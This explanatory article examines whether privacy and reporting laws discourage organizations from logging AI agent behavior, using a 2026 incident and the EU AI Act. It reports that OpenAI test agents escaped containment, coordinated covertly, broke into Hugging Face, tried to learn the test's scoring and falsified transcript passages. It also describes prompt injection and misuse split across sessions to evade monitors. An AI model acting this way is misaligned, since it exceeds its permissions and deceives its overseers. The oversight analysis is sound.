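# Do privacy rules push organizations to stop logging AI behavior?

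## What AI logs record and which legal duties come with them

An AI log records the requests people sent to an AI system, the answers it produced, the outside software it operated, and the times and user accounts involved. Engineers use these logs to fix faults, and investigators use them to find out why a system caused harm. Because the logs usually contain information about people, whoever stores them takes on legal duties. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to secure personal data, show people on request what is held about them, and delete the data once it has served its purpose. An organization that stores no log avoids most of that work, so the law may give organizations a reason to record less about their AI systems.

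The question has become more pressing as companies hand work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had broken into another company during a test. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, then urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst of them, according to The Decoder. People disagree about whether the law hinders such logging. One view is that the rules reward organizations for not knowing what their AI systems did. Another is that European law requires logs and rightly limits them, and a third attributes the pressure to delete logs to customers and courts. No published study appears to have measured the effect of privacy law on AI logs directly, so the answer depends largely on indirect evidence and on what a log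 contains.

### One request and the records it can leave

Keivan Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University and former adviser to the UK's data protection regulator, describes a typical case in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An AI agent sorts a user's mail, drafts replies and manages the calendar. The user asks it to arrange a follow-up with a Dr. Rossi. The agent reads recent messages for context, looks for a free slot and checks the travel time with a map service. It uploads the doctor's last message to an outside summarizer to extract possible dates, and uses a translation service outside the European Economic Area for an Italian phrase. It also finds an attached discharge note that mentions diabetes and adds the label "endocrinology" to the mailbox. The new appointment clashes with a "Union organizing meeting", so the agent has a scheduling plug-in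 negotiate another time with the meeting's attendees.

Suppose the user is an employee whose employer bought the agent from an AI company. The employer is the deployer, the organization that uses the system in its own work. The AI company is the provider, which develops or supplies the system. A cloud host may run the model on its own computers. Each step of the task could leave a record with several of these parties, if someone has set up the system to make one.

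| Step | What was said or produced | The record that it happened | Who could hold a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | Wording of the request | User account, time, session | Deployer, provider, cloud host |
| The agent reads mail and calendar | Messages, discharge note, meeting titles | Mailbox and files opened, permission used | Deployer; also provider or cloud host, once the text enters the model |
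| The model plans its next step | Reasoning text | Model version, duration, cost | Provider or cloud host; deployer, if it receives the reasoning |
| The agent calls outside tools | Text sent and text returned | Tool, time, credential, success or error | Deployer and each outside service |
| The agent stores its results | Mailbox label, notes for later tasks | Time and place of storage | Deployer |
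| The agent reports back | Final answer, messages to attendees | Recipient, time | Deployer, provider, scheduling service |

How much of this anyone can record depends on where the recording software sits. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, distinguish software built into the agent from software that intercepts traffic at a boundary, such as the gateway between the agent and its tools. Built-in software has direct access to information specific to the agent. Interception needs no access to the agent's internals, so it is the natural choice for a deployer that has bought a closed product, but it records only what crosses the boundary.

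The copies are also useful for different purposes. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that a deployer's logs may better explain how a tool affected the agent's overall behavior, while the tool provider's logs may reveal more about the effects of the tool itself. In Navaie's example, the summarizer's logs could show that it received the doctor's message, but not why.

Where records of the same model's behavior are stored can depend on how the customer bought access. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* covers the most capable versions of its Claude models. Under these practices, Anthropic handles the retained data of customers who buy directly, while the data of customers who use Amazon Bedrock or Google's agent platform stay in Amazon's or Google's cloud. An investigator who wants the full history of an incident may therefore have to ask several companies, each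 with its own retention period.

### Content and metadata

The second and third columns of the table separate content, which is what someone said or the system produced, from metadata, which records that something happened, when, and through which account or tool. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction and do not count a log that holds only identifiers, timestamps and status codes as a record of an agent's inputs and results. They also note that the logging framework determines the structure of the metadata, whereas prompts, retrieved documents and model messages are largely free text. A company can therefore decide in advance which metadata to collect, but it can hardly predict that an employee's scheduling request will put a diabetes diagnosis in its content logs.

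*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an audit record made up mostly of identifiers, labels and hashes, with the full content stored separately. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text. Anyone who later has the text can recompute the hash to check whether either has been changed. By the paper's calculation, at 512 bytes per event, a run with a thousand recorded events would produce about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. In principle, a company could delete the content early and keep the audit record for much longer.

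*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, lists four ways tool use can go wrong: the tool malfunctions, the agent selects the wrong tool, it supplies incorrect arguments, or it uses tools in an inappropriate sequence. Metadata would usually be enough for an investigator to reconstruct which tools the agent selected and in what order, but the arguments are content and would be lost if only metadata were kept. In the example, metadata alone would show that the agent contacted the scheduling plug-in through the employee's account at a particular minute, but the investigator would need the content to find out that it had tried to move a union meeting.

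EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it, and public advisories describe what happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that the advisories don't include enough information to explain why the assistant complied. To explain that, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning, nearly all of which is content.

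The same paper recommends that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default for an initial period, with timestamps, anonymized user and session identifiers, location data and model identifiers. They could extend the period if an investigation required it or if the agent worked in a risky setting such as personal finance. The incident report could contain a redacted version of these records. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that organizations have to weigh retention against storage costs and privacy, but they do not specify how long the initial period should be.

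Complete logs create considerable privacy risks. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a complete log may contain the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, personal data it retrieved and details of its access credentials, which makes the log a high-value target for attackers. Leaving out the content reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, because an employer that keeps only metadata still knows which employee used the agent, when, and with which tools, all of which is information about a person.

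### Screening a request and keeping it

A provider can look for misuse without keeping anything. In real-time screening, software checks each request or answer as it passes, blocks or flags it if necessary, and then discards the text. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as the older safeguard for customers with zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. Screening is quick, and it may be enough when a single request reveals its purpose. A retained log also lets someone compare today's request with last week's, or with one from another account.

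Some misuse can be detected only by comparing exchanges, because a person with a harmful aim can divide the work into parts that each look like ordinary business. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse across sessions, finds that current monitors miss it because they retain nothing from one session to the next. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that groups related activity from many accounts. In simulated traffic, it caught distributed misuse about 30% earlier than monitors that judge one transcript at a time, although the advantage narrowed as the volume of innocent traffic grew very large.

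Anthropic gives this as its reason for changing its policy. Since June 9, 2026, it has required prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be retained for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero data retention, though it offers some organizations another arrangement. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example after an automated system has flagged something, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

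An agent can also go wrong when nobody is misusing it, and the evidence may again be spread over many runs. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own past security tests for cases in which a model had reached real outside systems. In the larger search, published in September, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan had flagged. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. One of the four dated from January, and nobody had noticed it until August. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, it would have had none from January to search.

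The transcripts existed throughout those seven months, but storing them was not enough to expose the problem promptly. In its first account of the incidents, Anthropic accepted that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped expose the problem sooner, and that both the company and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, observed that at least some of the affected organizations learned what had happened only when Anthropic notified them, months after the earliest activity. The party that had caused the incident held the main evidence.

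### The Hugging Face investigation

The incident that prompted Anthropic's search is also the best-documented case of an investigation that depended on AI logs. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. Agents got out and, between July 11 and 13, compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

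Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that the company detected itself. The company used an AI model on its own computers to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. This allowed it to rebuild the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity in hours, when the work would normally have taken days. The company could tell that the intruder was an autonomous agent system but did not know which model powered the agents.

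OpenAI and Hugging Face traced a break-in at Hugging Face by matching their records. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19 about unusual activity inside the company's research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had left in an account on an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

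An earlier alert, on June 27, led OpenAI's responders to a test in which agents were using a software repository as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI therefore had the relevant records, and its staff had looked at some of them, but it did not respond adequately. The company now says that its current monitoring system, which examines agents' reasoning and actions as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, screening could have prevented the incident, though explaining it afterwards was a separate task.

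For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining two main sets of records. The first was a copy of the agents' message board, from which they extracted more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and written reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could reconstruct which agents had organized what.

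They established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, though they should have had no contact with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers. That finding rests on what the agents wrote while deciding what to do, so Hugging Face's event log could hardly have supported it.

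The completeness of the records made a large difference. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had interacted with the message board. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report as the work went on. To check for missing records, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

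Several weaknesses remained. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls. About 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that agents had falsified. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors too. The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI chose the dates covered, supplied the datasets and attested that the transcripts were unredacted.

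The case is good evidence that investigators need detailed content logs to answer some questions. It is weaker evidence about privacy law, because the logs came from OpenAI's own test runs, in which no customers wrote prompts. Investigating an agent like the one that wrote to Dr. Rossi would require the same kinds of records, but those would contain other people's mail.

### Four kinds of legal duty

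A company that keeps such records may face four kinds of duty, which begin at different moments.

Holding duties are those an organization has because it stores personal data. They include securing the data, answering access requests, deleting the data on time and reporting breaches. For example, if Dr. Rossi asks what information the employer has about them, the GDPR's right of access can cover the agent's stored traces as well as the mailbox.

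A reporting duty requires an organization to tell an authority about an event, usually once it learns of the event. Ezell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk", to report serious incidents.

A record-keeping duty requires an organization to create logs or keep them for a minimum time. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) cites the AI Act's automatic logging requirement for high-risk systems.

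A disclosure duty requires an organization to hand existing records to a court, an opponent in a lawsuit or an investigator. Chappidi and colleagues cite the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, as an example. It provides for judicial and administrative authorities to obtain records about a service's users.

Only holding duties are privacy rules in the strict sense. They protect the people whom the data describe, and they apply whether or not the AI system did anything wrong. A privacy law can also impose record-keeping duties. The GDPR, for example, requires those who process personal data to keep records of that processing. Breach reporting is a borderline case. It belongs with the holding duties because it presupposes stored personal data, but like other reporting duties, it takes effect when the organization learns of an incident.

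The duties can conflict. Holding duties grow with every additional record, so an organization can reduce them by storing less or deleting sooner. A reporting duty that depends on knowledge doesn't add to the burden of storing logs, but it may discourage an organization from reading them. Disclosure duties cover whatever records exist when someone demands them, which is another reason to delete early, at least until a dispute is foreseeable. Record-keeping duties, by contrast, require an organization to keep records. In the scheduling example, the doctor might want the uploaded message erased, an employee in a dispute over the union meeting might want to see the agent's reasoning, and an authority looking into the transfer of health data might want the whole trace preserved.

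Privacy rules and logging duties do not always conflict. Navaie argues in the IAPP article that a durable trace of each run, recording the tools used, the categories of data involved and where the data went, makes access requests far easier to answer and can also help meet the AI Act's logging rules. On that view, a duty to retain logs may even be a reason to record more metadata, though hardly a reason to keep every message in full.

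Public debate often treats the four as a single issue of privacy, or of compliance in general. Chappidi and colleagues discuss the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act together as laws that encourage record-keeping. That grouping suits a study of how organizations make records, but it is too broad for a dispute over why they might stop. Looser privacy rules might persuade a company to keep its logs if it deletes them because access requests are expensive to answer, but would not address its reason for deleting them if it fears a lawsuit.

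## The argument that the rules reward organizations for not looking

Critics say the current rules can reward ignorance in two ways. Uncertainty about privacy law may stop a company from creating logs, and a duty to report whatever it discovers may stop it from looking.

### The Telemetry Paradox

The fullest version of the first argument is in *ICLE Comments to NIST Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which the International Center for Law & Economics submitted in 2026 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency. The center has a free-market outlook, which helps explain its attention to the costs of regulation. The center calls the problem the "Telemetry Paradox". Telemetry is data that a system automatically records about its own activity, so an AI agent's telemetry is much the same as an AI log.

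The argument starts from the premise that companies need detailed records to secure AI agents. In one of the center's examples, a hospital uses an agent to help process insurance claims. An attacker could hide instructions in a document the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. The hospital needs logs of the agent's tool calls and reasoning to detect such attacks and unusual billing. In the other example, a software supplier's agent works in many customers' systems. The supplier needs to know what the agent normally does across sessions to notice when the agent has gained extra permissions or moved from one system into another.

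The next premise is that these records fall under several legal regimes whose boundaries are unclear. The hospital's logs can contain patients' health information. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, limits its use to the minimum necessary, and the GDPR's stricter rules for health data may also apply if some of the patients are European. For the software supplier, each customer's data-processing agreement may set its own retention limit, access controls and deletion date for the same stream of logs. Those terms come from contracts, so clearer statutes would remove only part of the difficulty.

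The center finds similar uncertainty in more general laws. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act has separate rules for intercepting messages in transit and for accessing stored ones, and it treats content differently from other data. Text that an agent sends to a tool might count as content under one provision and as system data under another. In Europe, the GDPR's duty to secure personal data can conflict with its limits on collecting and keeping that data. European regulators accept network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data. But an organization must document why its interest outweighs the privacy of the people concerned, and it can't be sure in advance that a regulator will agree.

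The center infers from this that firms will invest too little in logging. It says privacy law rarely prohibits monitoring outright, but uncertainty about the law makes logging more expensive because firms have to budget for legal review, retention tools and possible lawsuits. Too much monitoring can also expose a firm to a lawsuit over a specific violation, while the losses from too little are diffuse and hard to trace to a missing log. Waiting may look sensible if a future ruling could settle the matter. The center expects large platforms to absorb these costs and smaller deployers to delay. It also expects companies to keep the records that a particular law requires, such as HIPAA audit logs, and to neglect reasoning traces and comparisons across sessions, which can be more useful for security.

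The center accepts that some limits on monitoring protect people, including restrictions on general interception and on reusing security data to assess employees. Its objection is strongest for records with little personal detail, such as error codes and tool-call metadata, when a company restricts access to them and deletes them on schedule. But the hospital in its example also needs records of the agent's reasoning, which are content and could include a patient's diagnosis. The center's argument that logging poses little privacy risk therefore covers only some of the records that its security argument requires.

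### A duty to report without a duty to search

The second argument concerns what an organization must do once it finds a problem. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, de Mello Barreto (2025) considers laws that would make AI companies report misuse of their systems. De Mello Barreto warns that if companies have to report only the problems they discover, some may choose not to look.

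The commentary draws on a US statute about child sexual abuse material, section 2258A of title 18. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), an online service must report an apparent violation "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. The report goes to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children operates. The section does not require a service to monitor its users or their communications, or to search for such material.

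Finding the material therefore creates obligations that a service could have avoided by not searching. Congress increased them in 2024, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's current *Reporting requirements of providers*. A service that knowingly and willfully fails to report now faces a fine of up to $600,000 for a first failure, or $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. For later failures, the maximum is $850,000, or $1 million for services of that size. After reporting, a service must preserve the reported contents for a year, up from 90 days. This section of the code has no penalty for a service that never searched.

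Leaving out a duty to search has a constitutional advantage. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but generally not searches by private companies. If the government compelled a company to search its users' messages, a court could treat the search as the government's own. Appeals courts have upheld section 2258A because it mandates only reporting. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit explained that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching." Adding a duty to search would invite the constitutional challenge that the present wording avoids. That obstacle may be smaller for a rule requiring a company to examine what its own agents did in its own systems, since such a rule need not involve searching customers' communications.

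De Mello Barreto points to encryption as a way for companies to avoid a reporting duty. Meta reports abuse material that it finds on public Facebook feeds, but default encryption prevents it from detecting the same material on WhatsApp. AI providers could similarly run models on users' own devices, or develop ways to compute on encrypted text. Yet Meta still searches Facebook under the same statute, so a duty to report does not always stop a company from looking. Encryption also appeals to users who want private messages, so adopting it is not good evidence that a company was trying to avoid reports.

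### Mandatory disclosure and the decision to test

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) models a similar problem in product testing, where a seller can test its product's quality more easily than buyers can. It concludes that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." If a seller is free to stay silent, buyers may suspect that it is hiding a bad result, which gives the seller a reason to test and publish. If the law requires sellers to publish every result, a seller can credibly explain its silence by saying it has no results.

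Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, let the cost of testing vary between firms. Suppose that a firm earns a profit of π(h) when buyers know that its product causes an expected harm of h. Under mandatory disclosure, the firm tests only if the cost is no more than

E[π(h)] − π(E[h]).

The first term is the firm's average profit across all possible test results, if it must publish whatever it finds. The second is its profit if it doesn't test and buyers assume an average level of harm. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can withhold a bad result, and buyers can't tell that firm from one that never tested. Testing is then less risky, so more firms pay for it.

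Even so, either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can leave society better off in the model, since mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad news from firms that do test. The conclusions also hold when firms are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference, because buyers expect compensation and stop caring about the risk. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a regulator that may catch a firm concealing what it knows. In that model, stricter enforcement makes firms report less selectively but also search less for information.

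These results support the logic behind de Mello Barreto's warning, but they fit AI logs imperfectly. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, information affects a product's price and sales but doesn't help the firm make it safer. A company can use an agent's logs to fix faults, so it has a reason to keep them even if it might have to disclose them. The people an agent harms may also not be customers, in which case they had no chance to judge the company by its failure to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell add that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, mandatory disclosure would no longer discourage firms from acquiring it. For AI, that would favor combining a duty to report with a duty to keep logs.

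### What starts the reporting clock

A company's incentive to avoid knowledge depends partly on how much it must know before it has to report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Under SB 53, the reporting deadline runs from "discovering" a critical safety incident (Counsel Stack). Under the RAISE Act, it can also run from when a developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). The EU rule concerns high-risk AI systems and refers to both awareness of an incident and its likely cause (activeMind.legal, *Article 73*).

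| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours after discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours; 24 hours after discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
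| AI Act, Article 73, EU | Providers of high-risk systems | Establishing that the system caused a serious incident, or that this is reasonably likely | Immediately, and normally within 15 days of awareness of the incident |

An engineer might read a log showing that an agent has taken over outside computers, while managers postpone deciding whether to call it an incident. Under SB 53, the developer's lawyers could then argue that the developer has not yet discovered an incident. That argument would be harder to make in New York, where the facts in the log might be enough to start the reporting period. Under Article 73, the 15-day period can also start when a deployer, where applicable, becomes aware of the incident.

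In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission invited comments on how to apply the European rule. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission considers an indirect causal link between an AI system and harm enough to require a report. A provider would have to report an incorrect medical analysis by its system even if the patient was harmed only after a doctor acted on it. This broad test extends the duty to more cases, but someone still has to become aware of the harm.

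None of the three provisions expressly applies constructive knowledge, a standard that treats an organization as knowing what it should have known. New York's comes closest, but its objective test applies to facts the developer has already learned. The test makes it harder to avoid reporting by refusing to draw a conclusion from those facts, but a developer could still avoid it by not collecting the facts in the first place. A developer that stores its logs but never reads them could also argue that the reporting deadline had not started to run.

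For now, though, the two state laws probably give companies little reason to avoid looking, because they cover few organizations and SB 53, at least, covers few events. The hospital in the center's example deploys an agent but does not develop frontier models, so it would have no duty to report under either law. SB 53's critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) studies 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules or exceeded their permissions, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Nearly all appear to fall outside SB 53's definition. If lawmakers widened that definition but kept "discovering" as the trigger, companies would have more reason to avoid looking.

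### A worked example

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to log its AI agent's activity (all figures here are invented). It has a 10% chance of an incident each year, and logs would save it $300,000 if one occurred, mainly by helping it contain the damage. The logs cost $20,000 to run and $15,000 in privacy compliance. If they reveal an incident, the firm also faces $200,000 in reporting and litigation costs that it would otherwise have avoided.

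The expected benefit of logging is 10% of $300,000, or $30,000. The expected cost is $55,000, made up of $20,000 for running the logs, $15,000 for privacy compliance, and another $20,000 (10% of $200,000), so the firm does not log. The table shows what happens if policymakers remove one or both of the legal costs.

| | All costs | No privacy cost | No reporting or litigation cost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
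| Expected benefit | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected cost | $55,000 | $40,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| Does the firm log? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Logging pays if the yearly chance of an incident exceeds | 35% | 20% | About 12% | About 7% |

Removing the privacy cost alone does not change this firm's decision, but the last row shows that it would matter to a firm with a greater chance of an incident. With a 25% chance, for example, logging would bring in $75,000 and cost $85,000 with the privacy expense, or $70,000 without it. The same privacy rules can therefore change the decision at some firms and not at others.

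*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, gives some support for including the litigation cost. It argues that companies suppress the findings of forensic investigations because they fear the findings could become evidence of negligence. It cites evidence from cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI. This fear of liability, which has little to do with privacy, could also be a reason not to keep the logs that make an investigation possible.

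So far the example has counted only the firm's own costs and benefits. Suppose that, if an incident occurred, logs would also prevent $400,000 of harm to outsiders that the firm would not have had to pay for. This raises the expected benefit of logging by $40,000, to $70,000. Society would then gain from logging even if all $55,000 of the firm's expected costs were also costs to society. The true social cost is probably lower, because some of the litigation expense may be compensation to victims.

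Outsiders can also lose the chance to learn from the incident. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a case reaches a public incident database only if someone detects the harm, recognizes it as an AI failure and reports it, and a record survives. A firm has little financial reason to consider how useful its records are to other companies that use similar agents.

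The people whose information is in the logs are outsiders too. If keeping the logs caused them more than $15,000 in expected harm even after the firm complied with privacy law, the social advantage in this example could disappear. Litigation may also be how injured people get compensation, so its cost is not simply waste to remove. Some proposed remedies, such as safe harbors, are meant to preserve the logs while reducing that accountability as little as possible.

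### Is the uncertainty large enough to matter?

The weakest premise of the Telemetry Paradox is that legal uncertainty changes firms' decisions about logging. In the example, a firm with no reporting or litigation costs would stop logging if privacy compliance cost more than $10,000. With those costs included, the firm would lose $10,000 by logging even if privacy compliance cost nothing. Whether privacy law changes a firm's decision therefore depends on the actual amounts, which the International Center for Law & Economics does not measure.

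The center relies on studies of other decisions. It cites Nicholas Bloom, Stephen Bond and John Van Reenen, who studied investment in general and found that moving from low to high uncertainty roughly halved firms' first-year investment response to changes in demand. The usual explanation is that firms delay investments that are hard to reverse. The center describes a security-logging system as a large upfront expense, which may be true of the software and staff a company needs to analyze agent behavior. Basic logging is easier to reverse because a company can switch it off and delete the files, although deletion would not undo an earlier privacy violation.

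The center also uses the Gordon–Loeb model of how much a firm should spend on security. In an extension of the model, the best level of spending for society rarely exceeds 37% of the expected losses to others. The center infers from this that even modest legal ambiguity could eliminate much worthwhile monitoring. But a ceiling on sensible spending does not show how sharply spending falls when costs rise. The center also cites evidence that the GDPR led about a third of apps to leave Google's app store. This shows that privacy law can have large effects on firms, but it is little evidence of whether the firms that remained kept fewer security logs. Research on how much data firms stored after the GDPR is more relevant.

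Uncertainty can also push firms toward keeping more data. The center itself describes two cases brought by the US Federal Trade Commission, which accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards and ordered Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, to delete data that no longer served a legitimate business purpose. A cautious lawyer might read the first case as a warning against too little monitoring and the second as one against keeping data without a reason. A firm could address both concerns by keeping a documented security log with a fixed deletion date.

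The center also cites evidence suggesting that reporting duties can improve monitoring. In surveys by the EU's cybersecurity agency, incident-reporting mandates correlate with better detection and response. The correlation may have other causes, but one would expect the opposite if reporting duties mainly encouraged ignorance. Experiments show that people sometimes avoid inconvenient information, but not how often the desire to avoid it prevails in a company that also has security staff and regulators to satisfy.

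Companies have many other reasons to monitor poorly. The center cites an analysis of 27 enforcement cases in Singapore in which logging and monitoring were among the security controls that organizations most often failed to meet, and it attributes this to difficulty in putting standards into practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists a complex policy landscape as a barrier, but also a lack of trusted methods, weak organizational incentives, limited resources and the difficulty of logging across distributed systems, among others. The report does not estimate how much each barrier matters, so it cannot rule out a large effect of legal uncertainty on, say, a small hospital. Still, the number of other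 barriers makes it hard to assume that clearer law alone would fill the gaps in monitoring.

A recent change in British law may allow a better test. The center reports that the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 recognizes certain legitimate interests, including crime prevention, and so makes it easier for organizations to justify processing data for security. If legal uncertainty is a major obstacle to logging, British deployers should start keeping more detailed agent logs than similar organizations in the EU.

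## The argument that the law requires logs and is right to limit them

Regulators and privacy advocates argue that European law already requires many organizations to record what their systems do, and that an organization without records is less able to defend itself against accusations of wrongdoing. Privacy rules limit what organizations can record and how long they can keep it, because logs can harm the people they describe. If those limits lead a company to delete logs it no longer needs, the law is, in their view, working as intended.

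### Logging duties in the AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use.

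Article 12 sets a minimum for what remote biometric identification systems must log, though it does not list specific events for most other systems. Remote biometric identification includes software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. These systems must log at least when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The minimum therefore includes images of people the system matched, but not of passers-by it did not match.

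It is less clear how much content a hiring assistant, for example, would have to log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that Article 12 should be read to require more than a log of inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls and errors for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of real oversight. A company that wanted to log less could point out that Article 12 never mentions prompts or outputs, but it would still have to show that its log served the article's purposes.

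Two other articles determine who keeps the logs. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If an employer uses a hiring tool that runs entirely on the vendor's computers, and only the vendor controls the logs, then only the vendor has to keep them. Neither article requires the employer to obtain a copy.

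The six-month minimum applies unless EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The GDPR sets no fixed retention period but requires deletion once the data is no longer needed for its purpose. Because the AI Act requires organizations to keep logs for six months, they have a good reason to hold the data that long, and the GDPR would probably seldom require earlier deletion. But a more specific privacy rule could shorten the period, and an organization that keeps logs longer than the AI Act requires has to justify the extra time itself.

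Six months may also be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January 2026 incident, so a company that kept comparable logs for only six could have deleted them before noticing a similar one. The Act requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, which might mean keeping logs longer, but it leaves that judgment largely to the company.

### Postponement to 2027 and 2028

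None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the duties would have begun. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities.

The delay changed the dates but not the requirements, according to the updated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, lists 11 changes to the Act, none of them to the substance of Articles 12, 19 or 26. The start date now depends on the kind of system.

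| System | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028, although the Commission may limit duties that overlap with product law |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Through separate machinery rules, due to apply by August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
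| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030, even without a design change |
| Other AI systems, such as most email assistants | No duty under these articles |

The exemption for existing systems could matter for years. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same product without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A vendor that launched a hiring tool in 2027 could therefore still sell it to an employer in 2028 without meeting Article 12. AI products change often, so many may lose the exemption, but companies could dispute whether replacing the underlying AI model counts as a significant change.

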